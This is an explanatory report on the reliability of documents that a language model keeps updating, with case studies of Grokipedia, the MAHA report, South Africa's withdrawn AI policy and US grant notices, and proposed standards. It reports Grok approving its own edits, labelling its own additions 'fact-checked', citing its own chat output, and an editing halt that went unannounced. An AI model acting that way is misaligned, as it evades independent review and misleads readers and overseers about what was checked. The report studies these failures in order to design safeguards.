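The paper did well judged by its October forecast alone, but over the whole year it did worse than a forecaster who always said 50%, who would have scored 0.25. If the ministry decided in February not to buy early, it relied on January's forecast, the worst of the four. If the versions had been current for different lengths of time, the average would need to weight each by its number of days.

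The ministry can also use the old versions to check whether the updates were worth making. If the paper had kept its forecast at 30% all year, it would have scored 0.49, so the revisions improved its score. One question is too few to judge by because much of the result is luck, but with the same comparison over 50 questions, the ministry could see whether its updates added information or only changed the numbers.

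The scores are meaningful only if the question stays the same. If an update changes "more than 24 months" to "more than 30 months", that is a new forecast, and the ministry should still score the old one when its date arrives. Otherwise, an update could improve the paper's record by rewording or deleting forecasts that were going badly.

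## Grokipedia, an encyclopedia edited by its own model

Scoring the old versions of a document requires an accurate record of them. Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, damaged part of that record by rewriting its own articles. Elon Musk's company xAI launched the site on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. Its language model, Grok, writes and edits the articles and decides what they say.

Grokipedia opened with about 885,000 articles, many of them copied from Wikipedia, whose licence allows this. Musk said that programmers had told the model to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete" (Adair, *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, 2026). In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) compared nearly all the launch articles with their Wikipedia counterparts. They found that 56% of the Grokipedia articles carried a notice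 crediting Wikipedia. Some of the others also contained copied text, so the source of that text was unrecorded even before the first update. For example, the article on an Indian power station repeated Wikipedia's ungrammatical phrase "Commissioned on 1996".

By August 2026 the site had more than 6 million articles. It seems to be the largest public case of a language model running the whole update cycle, from proposing a change to publishing it.

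### Grok reviews its own suggestions

Readers can change Grokipedia only by highlighting a passage and suggesting an edit, which Grok approves or rejects. Each article has a public log of the suggestions and Grok's decisions. In the first months, the median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes, according to DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. The figure comes from the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University.

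Grok also suggests edits. The Tow Center's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (CJR, 2026) reports that the number of these suggestions jumped in December 2025 and that they soon made up more than three-quarters of all suggestions. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. At those rates, about three-quarters of accepted changes involved no person.

Grok turns down a third of its own suggestions, so it isn't approving everything automatically, but the acceptance rate doesn't show whether it rejects the right ones. On 31 January, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk, though the batch released the day before mentioned him several times. CJR does not report whether Grok accepted the suggestion. In another case, Grok suggested adding that the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez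 had refused an interview with a Fox News host, then rejected its own suggestion as too minor. That was sensible for an encyclopedia, but the decision was about the suggestion's importance rather than its truth.

When Grok reviews a suggestion that it wrote, it will probably miss its own factual errors unless the review turns up a new source. Gorbett and colleagues found that even different models share many of their errors.

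Grok's decisions also depended on how people worded their requests. In *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, Hart describes one addition that Grok refused as unnecessary and a similar one, phrased differently, that it accepted. This favors people who keep trying. If Grok had an independent 20% chance of accepting a false claim on each attempt, someone who tried five wordings would have a 67% chance of getting the claim accepted. On Wikipedia, volunteer administrators can block such a person or lock the page. Hart could not establish whether Grokipedia had any equivalent.

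### Five months without edits

Grok stopped reviewing suggestions around 24 April 2026, without an announcement from xAI. DiResta noticed that some suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks. She and Robertson first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, so they submitted a plain fact, that Musk's company SpaceX had gone public in June. Other users had been suggesting the same thing since the day after it happened, and Grok had not acted on those requests either.

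The researchers examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggestions. They found no decisions from the previous three months and 13,002 suggestions still waiting. To check whether Grok was still editing outside the queue, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April. The main text had not changed on any of them. By the rule of three (3 divided by the sample size), up to about 0.6% of similar pages could still have changed, but that would be very little for an encyclopedia that used to handle suggestions in minutes.

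The backlog may have started earlier. People submitted an average of 216 suggestions a week after April, or a little over 3,000 by early August. If both figures cover the same pages, roughly three-quarters of the 13,002 suggestions were already waiting when the reviews stopped.

Other parts of the system had failed or stopped before then, as the dates show.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Between 12 January and 5 March | The public feed of recent edits stops working |
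| 14 March | A mass rewrite apparently changes articles across the site |
| March to mid-April | Grok stops making its own suggestions, in stages |
| 24 April | Grok makes its last decisions on suggestions |
| 5 August | DiResta and Robertson publish their findings |
| Late September | Editing resumes |
| 1 October | Version 0.3 appears |

An encyclopedia can pause without misleading readers if it tells them. Grokipedia posted no notice, which DiResta, interviewed in Klonick, DiResta and Patja's *Grokipedia’s Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta* (2026), considered a bigger problem than the pause itself. People kept submitting suggestions because the form still worked. The page for recent edits said "No live edits available right now", as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *称要超越维基百科，马斯克的AI百科Grokipedia已三个多月无更新* (2026). Visitors could easily have taken this for a brief lull in editing.

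The people most affected were a few very active volunteers. Thirteen of them had made nearly 40,000 suggestions, 42.6% of all suggestions from people. One wrote on X that someone he identified as an xAI employee had acknowledged his complaint but could not say what was happening. The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating* reports that xAI did not respond to The Verge's questions.

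When editing resumed in late September, some of the missed updates appeared quickly. The blogger Camestros Felapton noticed in *Slopopedia lurches back* (2026) that the actor Sam Neill was now listed as dead and Andy Burnham as prime minister instead of mayor of Greater Manchester. Less prominent pages still had many errors. Version 0.3 followed on 1 October with a new logo, a new home page and a live page that shows more recent edits at once, according to IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026). In November, Adair still described the stoppage as mysterious.

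When updates stop silently, every page misses them at once, but each page still looks normal. The SpaceX test can detect this with little effort. The ministry with the invented paper on power transformers could submit one new, well-documented fact to its own system each month and check whether it reached the text. If it didn't, the ministry would know within weeks that the updates had failed.

### Why the log contradicted the articles

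The edit log was the main public evidence of how Grok managed the encyclopedia, and it became unreliable before the reviews stopped. Each suggestion was tied to the exact passage the user had highlighted, which works as long as the passage keeps its wording.

Suppose the ministry's paper had a log of this kind. In January, a reader highlights "delivery takes two years" and suggests adding that the figure comes from four manufacturers. The model accepts the suggestion. In March, it rewrites the whole paper, and the sentence becomes "The four manufacturers surveyed report delivery times of about two years." The new sentence keeps the reader's correction but not the highlighted words, so software that searches for those words finds nothing. If the software treats a missing passage as a failed edit, it changes the January entry from "accepted" to "rejected".

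Something like this seems to have happened across Grokipedia after the rewrite of 14 March. DiResta and Robertson compared the Tow Center's copy of the log with the live site and found that many accepted edits now appeared as rejected, with the error message "Highlighted section not found". In several cases they checked, the article still appeared to contain the change.

The article on the actress Prunella Scales is the clearest example. The Tow Center's copy records ten edits from the launch week, all approved. On the live site, nine of the ten had become rejections, although their content appeared to be in the article. An auditor who had only the live log would calculate an acceptance rate of 10% instead of 100%. The auditor would also find nine changes in the text with no accepted suggestion to explain them, and might conclude that Grok made them for some other reason.

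The log failed because it used one label for both whether Grok had accepted an edit and whether the highlighted passage still existed. A later rewrite can remove the passage, but it can't change whether Grok accepted the edit in October 2025. A log that recorded the two separately could show "accepted in October 2025, passage no longer found". That would be accurate, but it wouldn't show whether the correction survived in other words or disappeared in the rewrite. To show that, the log would need an identifier for each claim that stays the same when the wording changes.

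Wrong labels can also distort later research. DiResta and Robertson report that the system approved 76.5% of factual edits before April. If they calculated this from the live log, they counted some accepted edits as rejections, and the true rate was higher.

Nobody could have found the relabelling from the live site alone. The evidence survived because the Tow Center had copied the log from the public feed. That feed stopped working some time before 5 March, so edits from the weeks just before the rewrite may have no outside copy. An organisation that wants outsiders to trust its log should therefore let them keep copies, ideally from the first day.

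Wikipedia's edit history doesn't have this weakness because it stores the full text of every version, with the time and the account that made the change. Software finds the differences by comparing two stored versions. Rewriting a whole article adds one version and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. A reader can find when a sentence first appeared, who added it, and what other editors said about it on the article's discussion page.

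This openness takes a lot of work. The Next Web reports that volunteers make around a quarter of a million edits a day. A public history also helps only if someone reads it. But storing the versions takes little effort and doesn't depend on the volunteers. A ministry could save the complete text of its paper at every update, even if a language model did all the editing, and later rewrites would leave the earlier versions intact.

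### What the articles add and what they cite

Grokipedia has strengths. Its suggestion log included genuine corrections, along with spam and attempts at political bias. DiResta called her own biography "two-thirds fantastic and one-third insane", and said the good part went far deeper than anything Wikipedia would have. Triedman and Mantzarlis give the example of the Canadian actress Ellen David. Wikipedia covered her career in one long sentence of film titles, while Grokipedia had a readable summary and a table of her roles.

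Adair, a journalism professor who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reached a similarly mixed verdict after reading two Grokipedia articles about himself. One credited him with another Bill Adair's 19-year career in minor league baseball. The other was about the right man, but it was 5,600 words long, explained PolitiFact's rating scale eight times and contained 32 errors. Wikipedia's article about him was 700 words long and had no errors.

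Yet Adair thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn from Grokipedia. He says AI was good at finding obscure details online and could add balance, since Wikipedia's article about him underemphasized the larger events of his career and contained no criticism of his work. Only seven of the 32 errors were details that Grok seemed to have invented. People are well placed to check their own biographies, but two articles are too few to estimate an error rate for 6 million.

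Both of Adair's articles carried a label saying that Grok had fact-checked them. PolitiFact found the same label on other articles where Grok had added text to Wikipedia's version. The additions lacked references, cited sources that did not support them, or made misleading or opinionated claims. Because Grok both wrote and checked these additions, the label is not evidence of independent review.

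Grokipedia's sources were also weaker than Wikipedia's. Triedman and Mantzarlis compared the two encyclopedias when Grokipedia launched, using a list that Wikipedia's editors keep of 880 websites whose reliability they have often debated.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sites | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sites | 2.9% | 5.4% |
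| Citations to "blacklisted" sites | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles that cite a "blacklisted" site | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Grokipedia's articles had about twice as many citations as Wikipedia's, which gives each article more chances to include a bad one. But that alone would raise the last figure only from 0.6% to about 1.2%. Among articles on controversial topics, 21.7% cited a blacklisted site. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times, and Wikipedia cited neither.

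The list favours Wikipedia, since Wikipedia's editors wrote it and try to follow it. Triedman also does contract work for Wikimedia Enterprise, a commercial arm of the foundation behind Wikipedia, though he did this study independently. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with reliability scores from outside experts, and Wikipedia again did better. It took 27.4% of its citations from sites in the upper part of that scale, compared with 21.3% for Grokipedia. Neither the list nor the scores cover most of the sources the two encyclopedias cite.

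*How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compared 17,790 pairs of articles and found that Grokipedia had more references in total but fewer per word, because its articles are much longer. A reader therefore has fewer references to check a typical passage against. Where the two encyclopedias differed sharply, Grokipedia's news sources also leaned further to the right, mainly in articles on history, religion, literature and art.

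### How an encyclopedia comes to cite itself

Grokipedia sometimes cited Grok itself. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations to conversations with Grok that users had shared on X, and another 232 to Grok's account there. These citations are few for 885,000 articles, but they show how a model can use its own output as evidence.

Grokipedia's article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium, says in its opening section that a food contamination scandal in 1999 had damaged public trust in Belgian institutions. The citation leads to a conversation in which a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt. Grok's answer included the claim about the scandal and ended with a warning that some of the dirt was solid and "some speculative". Grokipedia kept the claim but left out the warning, so a reader who didn't follow the citation would take the claim as established.

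Triedman and Mantzarlis call this "LLM auto-citogenesis". It becomes harder to detect once other AI systems cite the encyclopedia. DiResta and Robertson cite an analysis by the marketing firm Ahrefs that found about 356,000 citations to Grokipedia in AI systems' answers by March 2026, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. That was about 1.4% of Wikipedia's total of about 25 million.

A loop could form in five steps. Grok makes a claim in a conversation, and Grokipedia cites the conversation. ChatGPT then repeats the claim with a link to Grokipedia, and a blogger repeats ChatGPT's answer without a link. When Grok next updates the article, it finds the blog post and adds it as a second source. The first two steps happened in Verhofstadt's article, and the third happens to Grokipedia's articles in general, but nobody seems to have traced a claim through all five.

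Copied sources matter because people and models give a claim more weight when several sources agree. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a website is three times as likely to publish it if it is true than if it is false. If one such website publishes the claim, the probability that it is true rises to 75%. If three websites publish it after checking it independently, the probability rises to about 96%. If two of the three copied the first, the correct probability is still 75%, but a model that counts all three as independent will arrive at 96%.

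After DiResta and Robertson published their findings on the halt, a reply from Grok's account on X confirmed that the encyclopedia had accepted no edits since April. DiResta wondered whether Grok's reply was based on their article. If so, anyone who took it as confirmation from xAI was counting the same evidence twice.

The ministry's transformer paper could start a loop as well. Suppose an update wrongly gives the delivery time as 42 months, and a trade newsletter repeats the figure without naming a source. At the next update, the system finds the newsletter and cites it. A checker who follows the citation will see 42 months there and approve it. The checker would need to ask where the newsletter got the figure, and reject it as support unless the figure came from the newsletter's own interviews with manufacturers or another source independent of the paper.

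## Official reports with invented sources, and how they were corrected

A newsletter that repeats the transformer paper's own mistake is poor evidence, but a checker can at least read it. The White House's *MAHA report* on children's health (May 2025) cited studies that nobody could find. The report, named after the slogan "Make America Healthy Again", came from a commission of cabinet officials and government scientists led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The commission was due to publish a strategy that August, so errors in the report could have carried over into policy.

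People issued this report, as well as the South African policy draft and the American grant notices that had the same fault a year later. A chatbot probably supplied some of the references, but no system was updating these documents by itself, so the cases can't show how often a self-updating analysis would invent a source. They do show that human reviewers let false references through, and how officials respond when someone finds them in a document the officials want to keep.

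### Invented and misread studies

Reporters from NOTUS, a Washington news site, contacted researchers named in the report's references. Their article, *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*, identified seven sources that appear not to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes had not written the paper on adolescent anxiety that the commission credited to her. The journal was real, but the cited issue contained no such paper, and the link did not work. Harold Farber, a lung specialist, denied writing the study cited for the commission's claim that 25–40% of mild asthma cases are "overprescribed".

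The commission also misread real studies. It cited one on light and sleep as evidence about children, but the researchers had tested college students. It said that antipsychotic prescriptions for children rose by 800% between 1993 and 2009. The cited paper reported an eightfold increase (a 700% rise) between 1995 and 2005.

A claim with a false reference can still be true. The commission cited the nonexistent Keyes paper for its statement that 20–25% of adolescents reported symptoms of anxiety and 15–20% reported symptoms of depression. *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025) reports that an analysis by the health research organisation KFF gives figures of 21% and 17%, but readers could not have learned this by following the commission's reference.

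### Signs that someone had used a chatbot

The strongest sign of AI use was the marker "oaicite" in some of the links. ChatGPT users have reported finding it in ChatGPT's output, and people have no reason to type it. The marker shows that someone copied those references from ChatGPT, but not who wrote the surrounding text or where the seven invented sources came from.

For those, experts relied on the form of the references. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, told Tuquero that AI-generated citations often copy the structure of academic references without leading to an actual source. The invented references were correctly formatted, named reputable journals and had realistic identification numbers.

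Repeated footnotes and dead links were weaker signs of AI use, because careful writers also cite a source twice and web pages disappear. *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, a Washington Post article reprinted in the Daily Herald, reports that an early version had 522 footnotes. At least 37 appeared more than once, and at least 21 links were dead. When reporters asked whether the commission had used AI, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, referred them to the health department, which did not answer Tuquero's questions.

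### A correction without a record

Leavitt blamed "formatting issues", and the health department said that "the substance of the MAHA report remains the same". Some of the faults, such as dead links and wrong issue numbers, could plausibly be called formatting errors, but citing an invented study, or a real study that covered the wrong group of people, could not.

The White House had begun correcting the report before NOTUS published its findings on 29 May. In a version from earlier that week, notes in five references described changes made on 27 May. As reporters found more errors, the White House stopped marking its changes and removed the existing notes. It also deleted one "oaicite" marker that afternoon and another in the evening. In a follow-up article, NOTUS counted at least 18 references that the White House had edited or replaced. Reporters could reconstruct the changes only because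 the Wayback Machine, an internet archive, had kept old versions. Outside copies similarly exposed the faults in Grokipedia's edit log.

Some corrections improved the report. The first version linked poor mental health in teenagers to "single-family homes", a type of house. The revised version, *The MAHA Report* (2025), changed the phrase to "single-parent family homes". It also cited the KFF analysis in place of the nonexistent Keyes paper, and the White House adjusted the percentages to match the analysis.

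Other corrections were incomplete. The first version cited a U.S. News article on school recess twice, under two authors who don't seem to have worked at U.S. News. The White House put the real author's name on one reference, but the other, three footnotes away, still has a wrong name in a June 2025 copy of the report.

The revised report also cites "references 391, 399, and 400" for its comparison of American and Japanese prescriptions for ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder), but these references are about online censorship and the benefits of nature. The British and Japanese studies are in notes 423 and 424, so 399 and 400 are probably left over from a draft with 24 fewer notes before that point. The first version had the same error, which a permanent identifier for each source would have prevented.

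### One claim, two unsuitable sources

The commission claimed that psychotherapy alone treats children's mental health problems at least as well as drugs do, and first cited a review of antidepressants for young people as support. Joanne McKenzie, one of the review's statisticians, told NOTUS that the researchers had compared antidepressants with each other and with a placebo, and had not included psychotherapy.

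The White House then replaced this source with an overview by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers. Cuijpers told NOTUS that this was wrong too, because the research covered only adults.

| What the claim needs | First source | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about children or adolescents | Yes | No |
| Evidence about psychotherapy | No | Yes |
| A comparison of therapy with drugs in children | No | No |

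Citing both sources together would not have helped. Cuijpers said treatments for depression work differently in adolescents and adults, so a result for adults can't make up for what the review of young people lacks. He added that there was no evidence that therapy works better than antidepressants in adolescents. The two might work equally well, but the commission would have needed a different study to show that.

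The first source appears to be a review that the commission also cited elsewhere in the report, where it fits the statement that newer antidepressants reduce children's depression only slightly. A checker therefore has to compare a source with each claim it is cited for.

### Existing, being relevant and supporting the claim

A source exists if a real document has the authors, title, journal and date given in the reference. It is relevant if it is about the subject of the claim. It supports the claim if its findings show what the claim states, for the same people, place and period, and with the same degree of certainty. The table applies these three tests to references from both versions of the report.

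| Claim | Source | Exists? | Relevant? | Supports the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–25% of adolescents report anxiety | The supposed Keyes paper | No | – | – |
| Nearly 60% of 12- to 15-year-olds lack healthy heart and lung fitness | A 2024 heart association statement on environmental exposures | Yes | No | No |
| School recess has declined since the 1970s | A comparison of 8- and 9-year-olds with and without daily recess | Yes | Yes | No, it measured classroom behaviour |
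| Therapy works at least as well as drugs for children | Cuijpers's overview | Yes | Yes | No, it covered adults |
| Doctors overprescribe oral steroids for mild asthma | Farber's study of one Texas insurance programme | Yes | Yes | Only for that programme |
| About 20% of adolescents report anxiety | KFF's analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Software can check whether a source exists by looking up its details in a database. It should check every reference, because small samples easily miss a few invented ones. If seven of 522 footnotes were invented, a random check of 30 would miss all seven about two-thirds of the time.

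A reader can usually tell from the title or summary whether a paper is relevant. Checking whether it supports the claim takes longer, because it means reading the methods and results. NOTUS's reporters took a shortcut by asking the researchers. Researchers may have their own views on how others should use their work, but anyone can check in the paper whether the study covered children.

The corrections made some of the remaining faults harder to find. A program that looked up every reference would have flagged the supposed Farber study in the first version. It would accept the replacement because that study is real, although Farber had already told NOTUS that applying the real study's results to the whole country would take a "tremendous leap of faith".

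### When the conclusion comes first

When a source turns out to be false, an editor can review the evidence on the subject and may then change or delete the sentence that cited the source. Or the editor can keep the sentence and search for another source until one seems to fit.

A source found in the second way is much weaker evidence. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and each study on the subject has a 30% chance of seeming to support it if it is true and a 5% chance if it is false. If an editor picks one study without knowing its results and it seems to support the claim, the probability that the claim is true rises to about 86%.

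If the editor instead reads up to 50 independent studies and stops at the first one that fits, they are almost certain to find one if the claim is true, but still have a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, chance if it is false. Finding a supporting study therefore raises the probability that the claim is true only to 52%, yet the finished document has the same footnote in both cases.

Checking that a source exists can't reveal that an editor chose the one study out of 50 that supports a claim. Checking that the source supports the claim may not reveal it either, because the study may have found what the editor says it found. This is one reason medical reviewers set their search method and their criteria for including studies in advance.

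Nobody outside the government knows what instructions the White House's editors had, so this account of how they worked is an inference. It fits the psychotherapy claim, where a second unsuitable source replaced the first. It also fits the health department's assurance, on the day of the corrections, that the substance was the same.

But the editors did change some individual claims, while keeping the broader argument that American children take too many drugs. They removed the figure of 25–40% for asthma and wrote only that there was "evidence of overprescription". The first version cited two invented articles to link drug advertising to inappropriate requests from parents. The revised version says that advertising "is believed to encourage" greater use of such drugs, and cites a real study from 2006.

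Tuquero was less critical than NOTUS. She wrote that the new sources backed the report's findings, which is true of the KFF analysis but overstates the support from the asthma study.

A self-updating system could make the same mistake if it were told to repair broken citations without changing the text, even though that instruction seems sensible given how much damage rewriting can do. If the link to the survey in the ministry's transformer paper stopped working, the model might search for any page that mentions "18 to 24 months" and settle on an article about a different kind of transformer. As with the stockpile calculation, it would be safer to have the model start again without the old sentence.

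### South Africa withdraws its draft

South Africa's government responded differently when it found false references in its draft national AI policy. The cabinet had approved the draft, and the communications department published it for comment on 10 April 2026. The organisation Article One complained to the minister, Solly Malatsi, on 24 April. According to Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings*, the news site News24 reported the next day that at least six of the 67 references were fictitious.

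That is 9% of the references, compared with about 1% of the footnotes in the MAHA report, though both figures cover only the false references that someone noticed. The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy* reports that the false South African references were fake articles in real journals. Checking only that the journals existed would not have caught them.

Malatsi withdrew the whole draft on 26 April. In a statement that Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* reproduces in full, he said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the draft's credibility. He said the most plausible explanation was that the draft included AI-generated citations that nobody had properly checked, and he promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality control. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy*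 (2026) points out that the draft itself had called for human oversight of AI.

Withdrawing the policy lets officials reconsider the text as well as the footnotes, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. The law firm Fasken expects the policy's direction to stay much the same, because the government's 2024 AI framework still stands and will shape the next draft. A new version could reach the same conclusions with real sources, and readers would still need to know whether those sources had influenced the conclusions.

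DLA Piper, another law firm, expects the draft's withdrawal to delay the policy, possibly considerably. Still, the comparison with the White House is not entirely fair, because a draft that is open for comment is easier to withdraw than a report that a government has already presented as finished.

### A US court and the health department's grant notices

In June 2026 the US health department invited applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. The new rules required programmes to include abstinence education and "body literacy", which the department defined as understanding how a healthy body functions. Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued. On 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper blocked the policy while the case continues.

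Cooper wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) that some of the cited studies appeared not to exist or not to support the department's statements, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". According to a declaration filed by the plaintiffs, five of the seven cited articles could not be found as cited. Two seemed to be completely made up, and three had titles similar to those of real articles in other journals. A careless checker who searched only by title might therefore have accepted those three.

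Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article that attributes these numbers to Cooper, the judge. The numbers are right, but they came from one side in the lawsuit, and attributing them to a judge makes them seem better established than they are.

Techdirt's headline also overstates the ruling. Cooper (2026), in *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, barred the department from carrying out the policy and did not mention AI. The false citations take up part of one paragraph in a 61-page opinion. Cooper's main reasons were that the requirements were vague, conflicted with the evidence and departed from earlier policy without a proper explanation. The ruling is only preliminary, and Cooper might well have blocked the policy even if all seven references had been accurate.

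Better references may not have existed either. By law, most of the grant money must go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective. The department acknowledged a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy, and the plaintiffs presented evidence, which the government had not contested, that no existing programme met the new requirements.

The opinion also applies the rule that courts judge a US agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, which limits the use of new reasons later. At the hearing, the government's lawyers said that not all teaching under the grants had to cover abstinence or body literacy. Cooper did not accept this because it came from the lawyers rather than the agency and contradicted the notices.

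He applied the rule to the grant requirements, not to the citations, but by the same reasoning an agency presumably couldn't defend an old decision with studies it found later, though it could still base a new decision on them. The ministry could follow the same rule by keeping the version of the transformer paper it used for each decision, with its original sources. If an update later found a better source, the ministry could use it to reconsider the purchase, but not to make the original decision look better supported than it was.

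## Standards for AI-maintained strategy documents

Nobody seems to have published a standard for strategy documents that a language model revises. Three sets of rules cover parts of the problem: guidance for reviewers who use AI, directives on how US intelligence analysts explain and source their judgments, and a format for recording where information came from.

### Rules for using AI in evidence reviews

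RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis) is a collection of three papers by more than 30 people from organisations that produce evidence reviews. The first version dates from September 2024 and the three-paper version from summer 2025 (Thomas and Hair, *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*). The latest guidance came out in spring 2026.

*Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out what Cochrane and three similar organisations expect of review authors. Authors remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. They may use it, under human oversight, if they can show that it won't make the review less rigorous. If a tool makes or suggests judgments, they must report its name, version and date of use, what they used it for, and its limitations.

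The 2026 guidance sorts uses of AI into five categories, which Cochrane has reproduced.

| Category | Condition for using the output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Authors allow for known limitations | Grouping papers by theme to explore a field |
| Human verification | A person checks it, usually all of it | Drafting a review's protocol |
| Validation within the review | Authors test the tool on their own review and find it good enough | Screening studies |
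| Exploratory | People rework it extensively, or use it only as an extra | Drafting a search strategy |
| Not acceptable | None | Having a language model pool results across studies |

The last two examples come from *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a summary by Nested Knowledge, which sells review software. By its reading, authors should not use AI to interpret results or summarise across studies. Synthesis involves deciding whether studies can validly be combined, which a model that summarises text doesn't do.

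A self-updating strategy paper would break that rule, because its purpose is to weigh sources against each other. A ministry that followed RAISE strictly could let a model find and extract evidence, but its analysts would have to write the conclusions. The guidance describes the tools of February 2026, though, and stronger models have appeared since.

RAISE also doesn't settle when authors should retest a tool. In a workshop exercise about a living review from *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz tell authors to ask whether someone has recorded the model version and prompts, and whether the tool's performance can change over time. These are the right questions for a paper that may outlast several models, but the authors have to decide what to do about the answers.

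There is also no agreed level of accuracy. Cochrane acknowledges that experts have not agreed on how correct a review should be even when people do all the work. It is testing two AI tools, chosen from 48 submissions, in real reviews, with results expected in late 2026.

### How US intelligence analysts explain and source judgments

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. *Analytic Standards* (2015), or ICD 203, is ODNI's directive on the quality of analysis. Later amendments cover training and the official who hears complaints about biased analysis.

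ICD 203 requires analysts to state whether their major judgments differ from those they published before, and to explain what new information or reasoning led to any change. This rule would forbid most drift in major judgments, but it does not cover lesser claims. For example, an update could remove the reference to a survey from the transformer paper's sentence on delivery times without anyone having to explain why.

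Analysts who produce regular reports need to mention only the judgments that have changed, which saves time when people write every edition. In a self-updating paper, however, an unchanged judgment could mean either that the model confirmed it or that the update program has stopped working.

ICD 203 also gives each expression of likelihood a fixed range, such as 55–80% for "likely" and 20–45% for "unlikely". A checker can therefore treat a change from "unlikely" to "likely" as substantive. But the ranges are too wide for some decisions. In the steel-shortage example, a forecast could rise from 30% to 44%, passing the 40% threshold for buying early, and still be called "unlikely".

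ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or ICD 206, requires a citation wherever a judgment depends on a source. Analysts should cite the most original suitable source, which would rule out the trade newsletter that repeated the transformer paper's own mistake. They must also keep a record of sources that may change or disappear, generally for at least a year. For products with a stated time horizon, such as major estimates, the minimum is the shorter of that horizon or five years. A claim can stay in a self-updating paper longer than that, so the ministry should keep the evidence as long as any version that relies on it matters.

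ICD 206 offers outside readers little help, because agencies have to remove the sourcing information from products they release to the public.

A newer standard, ICS 206-01, deals with AI directly. Federal News Network reports that ODNI signed it on 2 December 2024. According to Pangea Research, analysts must describe an AI tool in enough detail for readers to judge its output, which can change with the model version or the prompt. If a data provider has repackaged someone else's information, analysts must also name the original owner and describe any changes.

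These rules treat AI as a source that an analyst consults. In a self-updating paper, the model also edits the text, so the ministry needs a record of what the model changed and deleted, as well as what it contributed.

### A common format for provenance

*PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards body W3C (World Wide Web Consortium), offers a way to write that record. Dublin Core, which maintains terms for describing documents, summarises a PROV entity as a physical, digital or conceptual thing with fixed aspects, such as one version of a paper. It summarises an activity as something that happens over a period of time and acts on entities, such as an update. PROV also records agents, the people or systems responsible for an activity, and derivations, which link each entity to the ones it came from.

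Suppose the ministry's model uses a new survey and the June version of the transformer paper to write the July version. The survey and both versions are entities, the update is an activity, and the model and the analyst who approved its work are agents. An auditor can trace the derivations back from the budget to the survey.

PROV doesn't test whether an edit was justified. If the model copies 24 months as 42, the record will still correctly show that the sentence came from the survey. The ministry also has to choose how finely to divide the paper. If it records only whole versions as entities, the auditor learns that the July paper used the survey, but not which of the paper's 200 claims did.

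### Nine rules for a self-updating paper

The following standard combines published rules with rules inferred from the cases. "Partly published" means existing guidance supports a narrower version of the rule.

| Rule | Basis | Failure it addresses | Test of compliance | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a claim register with permanent identifiers | Inferred, though PROV supplies a format | Errors that nobody can trace | Pick random sentences and look for their entries | Building the register |
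| Make separate edits, each with a reason and evidence | Partly published (ICD 203) | Drift | Compare versions with ordinary code and look for unexplained changes | Reviewing the edits |
| Save the source passages | Partly published (ICD 206) | Sources that change or disappear | Retrieve a random sample | Storage and copying rights |
| Use a separate checker with a checklist of qualifiers | Partly published (RAISE requires human oversight) | Inflated certainty | Give it altered claims and sound paraphrases | Good edits that it rejects |
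| Audit random claims and plant errors | Partly published (ICD 203 requires regular evaluation) | Errors that the checker misses | Have an outsider draw the sample and keep the answer key | Staff time |
| Rebuild the paper yearly without the old text | Inferred | Old mistakes that shape new reasoning | Inspect what the model received | Settling the differences |
| Date and score forecasts | Partly published (ICD 203 requires clear likelihoods and timing) | Failed forecasts that disappear | Look for expired forecasts without scores | Waiting for outcomes |
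| Publish a change log | Published for living reviews (PRISMA-LSR) | Silent corrections | Compare the log with outside copies | Removing sensitive details |
| Show a notice when updates stop | Partly published (the dated status notice for living reviews) | An abandoned paper that looks current | Switch off the updater in a trial | Very little |

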